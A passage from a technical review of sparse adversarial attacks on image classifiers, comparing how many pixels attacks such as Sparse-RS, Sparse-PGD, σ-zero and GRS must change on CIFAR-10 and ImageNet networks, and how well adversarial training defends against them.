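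The theorem's conditions are also far from those of image classification. If the inputs are random points on a sphere, the theorem allows only about √n/log n of them, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, and photographs are not close to perpendicular to one another. Vardi and colleagues relax the limit on the number of examples by applying it only to those whose score is exactly at the minimum. Their experiments on synthetic data went beyond the theorem, with up to n^1.5 examples and 100 to 8,000 hidden units. The same kind of vector, with a length far below √n, still flipped all the examples at or near the minimum, which were at least 92% of the total.

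Their analysis also shows how trained weights can differ from random draws. In the limit it describes, the weights of each hidden unit are a combination of training inputs, so a pixel that is black (value 0) in every training image has a weight of exactly zero. MNIST has such pixels near the border. An attacker who chose m of them would get a matrix of zeros, which would have probability zero if the weights were random. Shamir and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by choosing the 11 pixels that vary most.

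A robust network of the same kind exists, but ordinary training does not find it. This matters for the dispute about defences because the vulnerability then comes from the solutions that ordinary training favours, not from piecewise linearity. Adversarial training favours different solutions, and the theorem does not cover it.

### The Dimpled Manifold Model

Shamir and colleagues also explain adversarial examples by training. In their Dimpled Manifold Model, the network's decision boundary is dimpled and lies close to the surface of natural images. Just off that surface, near an image of a cat, is a "pseudo-guacamole", an image that the network labels as guacamole although it looks nothing like guacamole.

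The model also predicts how much adversarial training deepens the dimples. If the boundary lies a distance ε from an image, an attack moves the image by about 2ε, to the far side of the boundary. Training on such images with their correct labels makes the dimples about 2ε deeper. The boundary then has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes, which would explain why adversarial training is harder and reduces accuracy somewhat. A later version of the paper adds that once the dimples are deep, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the surface on which the images lie. This would explain why attacks on robust networks produce changes that resemble the target class.

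According to a rival explanation, images contain robust features, which people recognise, and non-robust features, which only the network uses. On this view, adversarial training makes the network rely on the robust features, so it learns something essentially different. In the dimpled model, adversarial training leaves the boundary much the same but moves it further from the images.

To test the model, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder and measured how much of each adversarial change lay along it. They divided the length of the whole change by the length of the part along the surface, so a high ratio means that the change is nearly perpendicular to the surface. Because the surface has few dimensions, even a change in a random direction gives a high ratio. They also restricted attacks to the surface and measured how much larger the changes had to be to succeed.

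| Images | Measured ratio | Ratio for a random direction | Distance along the surface, relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.70 |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset of the three where the change is closer to perpendicular to the surface than a random direction would be. On MNIST and ImageNet, it makes a smaller angle with the surface than a random direction would. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier handles it well, and they point out that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees. That is correct, but almost any direction in such a large space would also have an angle of more than 45 degrees.

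The distances in the last column are not separate evidence from the measured ratios. If a network is nearly linear around an image and the attack follows the gradient, an attacker confined to the surface must go further by the measured ratio, and the two columns agree closely. The same reasoning explains why the part of the change along the surface produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the total effect on the scores. In a linear network, these shares would be one divided by the square of the ratio, which is 7%, 3% and 3%.

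Artificial images, whose surface is known exactly, give the model stronger support. With two curved surfaces, the ratios were 33 and 18, compared with 4.9 for a random direction. With a flat surface, the ratio was 1, so the attack stayed entirely within the surface. Shamir and colleagues had expected this, because a linear boundary needs no dimples. The result still means that perpendicular attacks depend on the shape of the data and are not a general property of trained networks.

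The claim that training pulls the boundary towards the images also needs qualifying, because training accounts for only part of their closeness. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between test images and the boundary fell during the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. But Shamir and colleagues note that in such high dimensions the boundary is already quite close before training starts, as the theorems about random networks predict.

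The model's scale is too small for sparse attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests, an adversarial example lay at an L2 distance of about 0.3. Changing one colour pixel from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.7, nearly six times as far. A network with dimples several times deeper could therefore still be vulnerable to single-pixel changes, and a network could resist those changes even if its dimples were shallow in other directions.

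## How many pixels attacks need on undefended networks

Neither argument for universal vulnerability predicts how many valid changes it takes to fool a particular trained network, so researchers estimate this number by attacking the network. Testing every one-pixel change is feasible if the attacker sets red, green and blue only to 0 or 1. Each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image can then take eight colours, which gives 8,192 altered images to test. Changing five pixels gives about 3 × 10^17, so practical attacks have to search selectively.

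Some attacks look for any adversarial example that changes at most k pixels, and researchers run them at several values of k. Others first fool the network, then try to undo as many of the changes as possible, which gives one count for each image. Both methods give only upper bounds on the minimum number of pixels an attack must change.

### How the main attacks search

In 2017, Jiawei Su, Danilo Vargas and Kouichi Sakurai showed that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough to make a network misclassify an image. Their one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate changes, combines them and retains the better ones. Later attacks can change more pixels and search more efficiently.

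Sparse-RS, the random search in sAA, needs only the network's scores. It starts by giving k random pixels random colours. At each step, it restores some of the changed pixels and recolours the same number of others. It chooses both groups at random and sets every new colour value to 0 or 1. On ordinary networks, it keeps the swap only if the margin falls. It swaps several pixels at a time at first and one or two near the end.

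Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD attack uses the gradient to choose both the pixels and their colours. It gives every pixel a priority, and a mask selects the k pixels with the highest priorities. For example, if k is 2 and four pixels have priorities of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.3, the mask selects the first two. If the next gradient step raises the third priority to 1.0, the third pixel replaces the second. Most steps are too small to change the order, so the search can get stuck on one set of pixels. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row, the attack sets new random priorities.

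Sparse-PGD has two versions. The projected version adjusts only the colours of the selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version adjusts the colours of all pixels, so a pixel selected later already has a useful colour. sAA includes both because neither is stronger on every network.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, introduced an attack without a fixed budget. An attacker cannot minimise the number of changed coordinates by following a gradient, because that number jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a coordinate moves at all. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth sum. If d is the change to a coordinate, that coordinate contributes

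d² / (d² + 0.001)

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack minimises this sum together with a term that penalises correct answers.

The smooth sum leaves many tiny changes in place, and each still counts as a changed coordinate. σ-zero therefore cancels every change smaller than a threshold. It raises the threshold while the network misclassifies the image and lowers it when the network classifies the image correctly again. When Cinà and colleagues removed the threshold step in tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, the median adversarial example changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 coordinates.

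Gradient-guided random search (GRS), the new attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, combines ideas from Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD. Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps only improvements, but it uses the gradient to decide which swaps to try. For each unchanged pixel, it estimates how far the margin would fall if the pixel took the best available colour.

Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.6, 0.9), and the margin's gradient for its three values is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.1). Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.4. Setting green and blue to 0 should lower it by another 0.18 and 0.09. The best colour is therefore pure red, with a predicted fall of 0.67.

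GRS draws pixels at random, with a mild preference for those with the largest predictions. A pixel whose prediction is four standard deviations above the mean is only about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. GRS follows the gradient more closely when it chooses which changed pixels to restore, where a difference of just one standard deviation has the same effect. After a failed swap, it avoids the pixels it has just tried until another swap succeeds.

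### When the gradient misleads the attacker

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a sparse attack may turn a black pixel white. Suppose that raising one greyscale pixel by t changes the margin by −0.8t + 0.9t². The gradient at t = 0 is −0.8. If t is 0.03, a typical change in L-infinity attacks, the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.024, which is close to the true fall of 0.023. If t is 1, which turns a black pixel white, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.8, but the margin rises by 0.1.

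*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a general limit on this error. Let C be the number of colour values per pixel, and suppose the gradient for one pixel changes by at most λ per unit of distance that its colour moves. The prediction for a full change is then wrong by at most λC/2. In the example, C is 1 and λ is 1.8, so the limit is 0.9, equal to the error. The margin is certain to fall if the predicted fall is larger than the limit, but may rise if it is smaller. The gradient of a ReLU network changes in jumps, so the limit helps to explain why predictions fail but cannot be used to predict exactly when they will.

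The extreme case is gradient masking, in which gradients are so misleading that gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. It is usually associated with defences, but the paper's measurements show that gradients can be misleading on ordinary networks too. The researchers stopped a search shortly before its 1,000th step and, for each network, took 64 images for which it had not yet found an adversarial example. For each unchanged pixel, they then measured the true effect of also changing that pixel to the colour predicted to work best.

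On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the gradient's ranking of these pixels by predicted effect was uncorrelated with their true effects (rank correlation 0.00). On the ordinary ImageNet network, the correlation was −0.17, so the highest-ranked pixels were slightly worse choices than average. The gradient was more helpful for choosing a colour. It picked the best of the eight extreme colours 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance.

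The search had already run for hundreds of steps on these images without success, so they were harder to attack than average. The gradient was more useful early in the search. Before step 100, swaps proposed using it succeeded 1.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 times as often on ImageNet.

How much a wrong prediction matters depends on whether the attack keeps the bad step. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, including those that raise the margin, while Sparse-RS and GRS reject steps that raise it. Changing GRS to accept every swap raised robust accuracy from 6.0% to 17.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with five pixels, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on the ordinary ImageNet network with 50 pixels. Across all ten networks, the increase was between 9.1 and 29.2 percentage points, and it was largest on a network adversarially trained with Sparse-PGD. The networks were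 the same in both runs, so the apparent gain in robustness came entirely from weakening the attack.

A simplified model in the same paper shows why rejecting bad steps helps so much. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and succeeds once ten of the changed pixels are helpful. If the gradient contains no information and the attacker accepts every step, each attempt has at most a one in 70 million chance of success. If the attacker swaps one pixel at a time at random and keeps only improvements, success takes about 300 steps on average. It takes about 20 steps to find the first helpful pixel, which the attacker then keeps while looking for the next.

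### Results on ordinary networks

The table gives robust accuracy for two networks trained without defences. One classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other sorts 50,176-pixel photographs from the large ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. All pixel values are between 0 and 1.

| Network and budget | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
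| CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | 8.7% | 18.6% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 20 pixels | 23.9% | 42.7% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, 50 pixels | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 pixels | 0.3% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Changing ten pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, fools the network on all but one image in a thousand. On ImageNet, changing 100 pixels, only 0.2% of the image, has nearly the same effect. These results support claims (b) and (d) for ordinary networks, since the new pixel values are valid and the attacks find them. The search is also fast, with GRS taking 138 seconds on one graphics card to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by changing at most five pixels in each.

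The table also shows why researchers adopted an ensemble as the standard test. On ImageNet, Sparse-RS is the strongest member of sAA at 20 pixels, but projected Sparse-PGD is stronger at 50 and 100. A researcher who relied on a single attack could overestimate robustness at some budgets. The members also fail on different images, so sAA usually breaks more images than its best member.

To save time, sAA runs its three attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. All three are untargeted. Zhong and Liu found that one long untargeted run of Sparse-PGD was stronger than targeted runs with the same total number of gradient calculations.

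Even an ensemble gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Counting an image as broken if either sAA or GRS breaks it lowers measured robust accuracy from 5.7% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 at five pixels, and from 17.6% to 15.0% on ImageNet at 20 pixels. GRS alone roughly matches sAA on these two networks with less than half the computation, although sAA is clearly stronger on ImageNet at 100 pixels.

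Weaker attacks would have made these networks look much more robust. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels only once, by their gradients on the original image. When it changed five pixels, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 61.1% of images correctly. Zhong and Liu tested SparseFool, an older attack that treats the boundary between classes as flat, on another ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With 20 pixels, it left 17.5% of the images correctly classified, while both versions of Sparse-PGD left none.

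### Median counts in coordinates

Cinà and colleagues counted changed coordinates instead of pixels. Their attack, σ-zero, is also untargeted and keeps values within the valid range. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median number of changed coordinates was five, which span two to five pixels. σ-zero fooled this network on 99.2% of images by changing at most 24 coordinates, and on all of them by changing at most 50.

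On an ordinary ImageNet network, the median was also five. That figure counts images the network misclassified without any attack as zero, and the network's accuracy was only 76.5%, so the median for correctly classified images would be higher. It would probably still be at most 24, because σ-zero needed no more than that for 82.6% of all the images.

These medians also depend on which attack is used and how many steps it runs. Cutting σ-zero from 1,000 steps to 100 raised its median from 5 to 9 on CIFAR-10 and from 5 to 10 on ImageNet. Three other attacks that Cinà and colleagues ran on the same CIFAR-10 network had medians of 7, 27 and 126.

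### Comparison with the m + 1 prediction

The predicted number of coordinates, m + 1, is 11 for CIFAR-10 and 1,001 for ImageNet. The attacks on ImageNet needed far fewer. Changing 100 colour pixels, which contain at most 300 coordinates, reduced robust accuracy to 0.3%. σ-zero changed a median of five coordinates on both datasets, although the prediction for ImageNet is 91 times as high as for CIFAR-10.

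This does not contradict the 2019 argument, which is about targeted attacks. An attack needs to change fewer pixels if any wrong class counts as success, and more if pixel values must stay within the valid range.

Under the geometric argument, the number of classes need not matter for untargeted attacks. The attacker only has to raise one wrong class's score above the correct class's score. If a third class ends up with the highest score, the network is still wrong. The path-following algorithm could therefore track only the difference between the first two scores. It would have one equation to solve instead of m, so it would need one coordinate plus a spare to get past boundaries. If the changed coordinates can take any value, the predicted number needed is two, whether there are ten classes or 1,000.

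A fairer test of m + 1 requires targeted attacks. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, attacked three undefended networks with valid pixel values. They compared untargeted attacks with attacks that had to produce the class the network considered least likely. This is a suitable test because the prediction is supposed to hold for every target class. The table gives the smallest number of changed coordinates that any of the four attacks they compared achieved on each network:

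| Network | m + 1 | Any wrong class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 11 | 14 | 35 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1,001 | 141 | 691 |
| ImageNet, ViT-S16 | 1,001 | 165 | 631 |

Attacks needed 2.5 to 5 times as many coordinates to reach the least likely class as to cause any error. On ImageNet, the targeted counts are still below 1,001, so for these two networks m + 1 coordinates were more than enough in the attacks tested, even when values had to stay within the valid range.

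On CIFAR-10, the targeted count of 35 is about three times the predicted 11. The prediction allows pixels to take any value, so this gap is not evidence against claim (a). It suggests that 11 changes within the valid pixel range may be too few for the hardest target class. However, 35 is only an upper bound, and these attacks don't seem to find the fewest changes possible. The best of them needed 14 coordinates for an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, while σ-zero needed a median of five on a different ordinary network. If the targeted count were too high by the same factor, the true number would be about 12. The networks are too different for this to be a reliable estimate, but a better attack could remove the apparent conflict.

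Upper bounds for targeted attacks also vary widely between methods. One older attack follows the gradient and then keeps only the largest pixel changes. On ResNet-152, it altered 7,478 coordinates to reach the least likely class, almost 11 times as many as the best attack.

The targeted counts rise with the number of classes, from 35 on CIFAR-10 to between 631 and 691 on ImageNet. But this 18- to 20-fold increase is much smaller than the 91-fold increase in m + 1. The number of classes may also not be the cause, because ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images and the networks have different designs.

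The untargeted results in pixels leave the same uncertainty. With eight pixels, sAA reduced the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 0.6%, but it needed between 50 and 100 pixels to reduce the ImageNet network's below 1%. The CIFAR-10 network was still above 1% at five pixels, so the number of pixels needed is 6 to 20 times as large for ImageNet. The square root of the number of coordinates rises 7-fold, so image size could account for much of the difference, although two networks are too few to establish a rule.

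None of these comparisons changes only the number of classes. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 would be a cleaner experiment, because the images are the same size but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10. The geometric prediction would rise from 11 to 101. Researchers could train networks of the same design on both datasets, run the same targeted attack on each and see whether the attack changes more coordinates on CIFAR-100.

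## Whether adversarial training raises the number of pixels an attacker must change

The most direct test is to run the same attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks must change more pixels to fool the adversarially trained networks, even when the training used a different kind of attack. But the best-known results overstate the gain. An attack confined to two small patches fools the highest-scoring network on more images than attacks that may change any 20 pixels, so the 20-pixel attacks must have missed many adversarial examples.

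### How training against sparse attacks works

Zhong and Liu train networks against their own attack, Sparse-PGD. For every batch of training images, they run the attack for 20 steps and then adjust the weights. In the plain version, called sAT, the adjustment reduces the network's error on the attacked images. The other version, sTRADES, uses an objective called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019:

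loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x̃))

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the attacked image, y is the correct label, and f gives the network's probability for each class. The first term, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class on the original image. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack has shifted the probabilities, and β sets the weight of this term.

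Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked image. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so with β = 2 the loss is 0.557. If the attack had left the probabilities unchanged, the loss would be 0.105. The label appears only in the first term, so sTRADES trains the network to be accurate on original images and to keep its predictions stable under attack.

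The attack used in training may change far more pixels than the attacks used in testing. To prepare a network for 20 pixels, Zhong and Liu let the training attack change 120, about 12% of the image. They compared several training budgets for sTRADES:

| Training budget in pixels | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 20 pixels | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

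An attack with few steps often picks the wrong pixels. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that a larger pixel budget in training makes the chosen pixels overlap more with those sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) picks in testing.

Two other details matter almost as much. For each batch, Zhong and Liu choose at random between the projected and unprojected versions of Sparse-PGD. Using only one version lowers robust accuracy from 61.7% to about 40%. They also let the attack keep the same pixels for ten steps before it restarts, instead of the usual three, which raises robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%.

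They measured all these variants with sAA. Picking the highest-scoring variant favours truly robust networks, but also networks on which sAA happens to work badly.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows robust accuracy under sAA. Each row is for one network across budgets, except the last three, where Zhong and Liu trained a separate network for each budget.

| Training | No attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
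|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attacks (4 networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2 attacks (4 networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 attacks (2 networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD0, a sparse attack from 2019 | 77.5–90.6% | 13.9–15.1% | 5.6–7.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| sAT | 80.9–86.4% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
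| sTRADES | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

Training against L-infinity or L2 attacks, which change every pixel slightly, also helps against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. When the sAA attack can change 10 pixels, it makes the ordinary network misclassify nearly every image, but one L2-trained network still classifies 30.6% of the images correctly, and the others at least a third. Most of this protection is gone at 20 pixels.

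The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. Zhong and Liu suggest two reasons why training against L1 attacks carries over best to attacks that change few pixels. L1 distance is the closest convex substitute for the number of changed coordinates, and L1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse changes. These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because some of the L-infinity and L2 networks are larger than the others or were trained on extra generated images.

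The sAT results also show how unstable this kind of training is. The network that Zhong and Liu trained for 15 pixels scored 37.6% at that budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that an sAT network trained with 120-pixel attacks, the setting for a test budget of 20, scored 47.2% at 15 pixels, higher than the network trained specifically for that budget.

### Why an earlier defence looked strong

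Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced PGD0 in 2019 and also used it for adversarial training. PGD0 takes a gradient step and then projects the result back to the permitted number of changed pixels. It easily gets stuck on a poor choice of pixels. The table compares several attacks on an ordinary network and on one trained against PGD0 with the TRADES objective, all at 20 pixels:

| Attack | Ordinary network | PGD0-trained network |
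|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 17.5% | 85.1% |
| SAIF | 3.2% | 67.9% |
| PGD0 | 0.4% | 61.1% |
| CornerSearch | 1.2% | 24.1% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| sAA | 0.0% | 4.5% |

A researcher who tested this network only with PGD0 would have reported a robust accuracy of 61.1%. Training had made the network resistant to the changes that PGD0 finds, but other changes to 20 pixels still fooled it on almost every image. PGD0 had fooled the ordinary network on all but 0.4% of images, so an attack that works well on ordinary networks may be a poor test of networks trained against it.

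The same could be true of sTRADES and Sparse-PGD. Used alone, the two versions of Sparse-PGD leave sTRADES correct on 84.6% and 81.7% of images, while Sparse-RS, a random search that ignores the gradient, leaves it correct on 61.8%. sAA lowers accuracy to 61.7%, so almost all of its effect comes from Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu note that Sparse-RS was still improving when it stopped after 10,000 steps.

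### A retest with a new attack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* retested these networks with GRS, its gradient-guided random search. All the figures are robust accuracies at 20 pixels:

| Training | sAA | GRS | Images that neither attack breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks (5 networks) | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% | 2.6–7.4% |
| L2 attacks (4 networks) | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% | 3.9–11.1% |
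| sAT | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

Even the longer run of a GRS variant described in the first section failed on 55.3% of images against sTRADES, a much higher share than for the other networks.

The same paper measured how well the gradient predicts which pixels are worth changing. On the nine networks trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was between 0.11 and 0.28 shortly before the 1,000th step of a search. It was −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES, so on average the pixels ranked highest by the gradient were worse choices than the rest. GRS still beat Sparse-RS on sTRADES, and the paper does not establish why.

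σ-zero, the attack without a fixed budget, gives a similar picture. With at most 20 changed pixels, it left between 18.8% and 37.1% of images unbroken on the nine L-infinity and L2 networks, so its median count on each of them was 20 pixels or fewer. On sAT and sTRADES it left 78.4% and 85.8%, which puts its median above 20 on both. For sAT this is a clear overestimate, since sAA breaks more than half of the images with 15 pixels.

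### Patches break images that pixel attacks miss

Zhong and Liu also adapted their attacks to change solid square patches, which resemble stickers more than scattered pixels do. They tested ordinary networks, networks trained against scattered pixels, and networks trained against patches of the same shape. They used sTRADES for the adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and sAT on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

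| Permitted change | Pixels covered | Ordinary training | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on these patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any pixels | 20 | 0.0% | 61.7% | not applicable |
| CIFAR-10, two 3-by-3 patches | up to 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5-by-5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, any pixels | 200 | 0.0% | 61.2% | not applicable |
| ImageNet-100, two 10-by-10 patches | up to 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |

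Zhong and Liu conclude that robustness to scattered pixels carries over only partly to patches, because adversarially trained networks remain weak against kinds of change they were not trained on. But two 3-by-3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so any attack with them is also permitted under a budget of 20 arbitrary pixels. A perfect attack with that budget would therefore break at least as many images as any attack with the patches.

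The results for ordinary networks fit this rule, but those for networks trained against scattered-pixel attacks do not. On CIFAR-10, sTRADES classified 46.7% of images correctly under the patch attack and 61.7% under sAA, even though sAA has more freedom. Its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%, so sAA overestimated it by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet-100, the same comparison lowers the estimate of robust accuracy at 200 pixels from 61.2% to at most 10.0%. In each case, both tests appear to have used the same network, because the accuracy on unaltered images is the same.

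GRS missed many of these adversarial examples too, since even its longer run failed on 55.3% of CIFAR-10 images. Combining the patch attack with GRS and sAA would probably fool the network on even more images.

The settings of the attack may explain much of the difference. For patches, Zhong and Liu used colour steps 20 times smaller than for scattered pixels and kept a choice of position for 50 steps instead of 3. When they attacked sTRADES with one 5-by-5 patch, the size of the colour step made a large difference:

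| Colour step | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 26.7% | 33.8% | 41.5% | 47.9% | 58.1% |

Sparse-PGD uses a step size of 0.25 for scattered pixels, the worst value in this table. Zhong and Liu tested that choice on an L1-trained network, where step sizes from 0.0625 to 1 all gave results between 18.1% and 19.6%. Sparse-PGD with much smaller steps might therefore break many more images on sTRADES, even without patches.

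The patch attack also has far fewer positions to search. A 3-by-3 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 places, which gives about 400,000 pairs of positions, compared with more than 10^41 sets of 20 pixels. The smaller search space cannot be the whole explanation, because random search with patches left 65.5% of images unbroken, slightly more than random search with scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels may also work together, in which case a search that swaps one or two pixels at a time may reject the first pixel of a patch that works only as a whole.

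### Other image collections

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. Against the attacks researchers tried, robust accuracy at 10 pixels on CIFAR-100 was 0.1% for the ordinary network, 41.6% for sAT and 50.2% for sTRADES. On CIFAR-10, it was 57.4% for sAT and 71.6% for sTRADES. The defended networks were easier to fool on the dataset with more classes, so these results give no sign that more classes protect a network. However, the attacks were untargeted, so they do not test the prediction that targeted attacks need more changes when there are more classes.

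On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs, Zhong and Liu allowed 600 changed pixels, about 1.2% of the image. Robust accuracy was 0.3% for the ordinary network, 0.0% for a network trained against PGD0, and 85.4% for one trained with sAT. They had enlarged all the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, though many were originally much smaller, some only 15 pixels wide. Enlargement repeats or blends the original pixels, so a network that averages over neighbouring pixels could resist more changes than it could on the original photograph. Zhong and Liu did not report patch attacks on GTSRB, and the ImageNet-100 results suggest that such attacks could lower sAT's score considerably.

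For the full ImageNet collection, with 1,000 classes, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested networks trained against L-infinity attacks. Two of them have the same design as the ordinary network, ResNet-50:

| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training, first network | 19.1% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
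| ResNet-50, L-infinity training, second network | 16.9% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| XCiT-S12, L-infinity training | 46.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% |

Here training against L-infinity attacks makes almost no difference at 20 pixels and only a small one at 50 and 100. XCiT-S12 does much better, but it is a transformer, a different kind of network, and the paper tested no ordinarily trained version of it, so its design may account for part of the gain.

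### Training with a single attack step

Running twenty attack steps for every batch makes training slow. Zhong and colleagues needed more than five hours on one graphics card to train a CIFAR-10 network and 325 hours to train sAT on ImageNet-100. Using one step would save most of this time, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers robust accuracy at 20 pixels from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

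The cause is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only the weak attack used in training. One sAT network, trained with one-step attacks on 20 pixels, correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but it classified no images correctly under the sAA attack.

For L-infinity and L2 attacks, this failure comes from changes of the wrong size, and researchers can often prevent it by adjusting the step. Zhong and colleagues tested whether size was also the problem for sparse attacks. They scaled the one-step changes down to between 10% and 80% of their full size, and the network's accuracy on the results never fell below 69.1%. The one-step attack and sAA chose almost entirely different pixels, so the main problem was which pixels the one-step attack changed.

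Allowing a one-step attack to change more pixels during training makes it more likely to include the right ones, but it also makes training unstable. When the attack could change 120 pixels, the trained network's accuracy on unaltered images fell to 32.5%, and sAA still fooled it on every image.

Sparse attacks are harder to train against because a small change to the weights can change the attack abruptly. Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel, and changing pixel A raises the error by 1.00 while changing pixel B raises it by 0.99. If a weight update lowers A's effect to 0.98, the best attack switches from A to B. The network then trains on a different altered image, and the next weight update may point in a completely different direction.

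Zhong and colleagues show that the possible size of such a jump depends on how far apart two permitted attacks can be. Under common training budgets, the differences between two attacks, summed over all the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, can reach 720 for sparse attacks on 120 pixels, compared with about 193 for L-infinity attacks, 24 for L1 attacks and 1 for L2 attacks. They also compared the weight gradients produced by one-step and many-step attacks. The average distance between the two gradients was 15.8 for sparse attacks that could change only one pixel, and below 0.001 for each of the other three kinds of attack.

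Their remedy is to make the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, in two ways:

- **Soft labels.** A normal label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft label spreads some probability over the other classes, for instance by averaging the network's own earlier predictions for the image. Zhong and colleagues prove that this lowers their limit on how quickly the loss can change.
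- **A mixed loss.** The objective combines the error on the original image with the error on the attacked one. The original image stays the same when the attack jumps, so this part of the loss keeps the total from changing as much.

TRADES does both, since it includes the error on original images and uses the prediction on the original image as a soft label for the attacked one. Zhong and colleagues added averaged predictions as soft labels and random noise on the training images. The table shows robust accuracy at 20 pixels after one-step training:

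| Added to training | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Averaged predictions | 29.3% | 61.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 63.0% |

A mixed loss without soft labels reached only 2.6%, so soft labels appear to matter more than the mixed loss. The best one-step network took 50 minutes to train. The best 20-step network in the same tests, with the same additions, took 5 hours and 22 minutes and reached 65.5%.

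The one-step network also shows less sign of misleading gradients. It classified 67.2% and 67.7% of images correctly under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, close to its 65.4% under Sparse-RS. On the original sTRADES network, the gaps between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS were about 20 and 23 points. The one-step network's score of 63.0% may therefore be more reliable than the 61.7% for sTRADES, but Zhong and colleagues did not test the one-step network against patches.

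### The cost in ordinary accuracy

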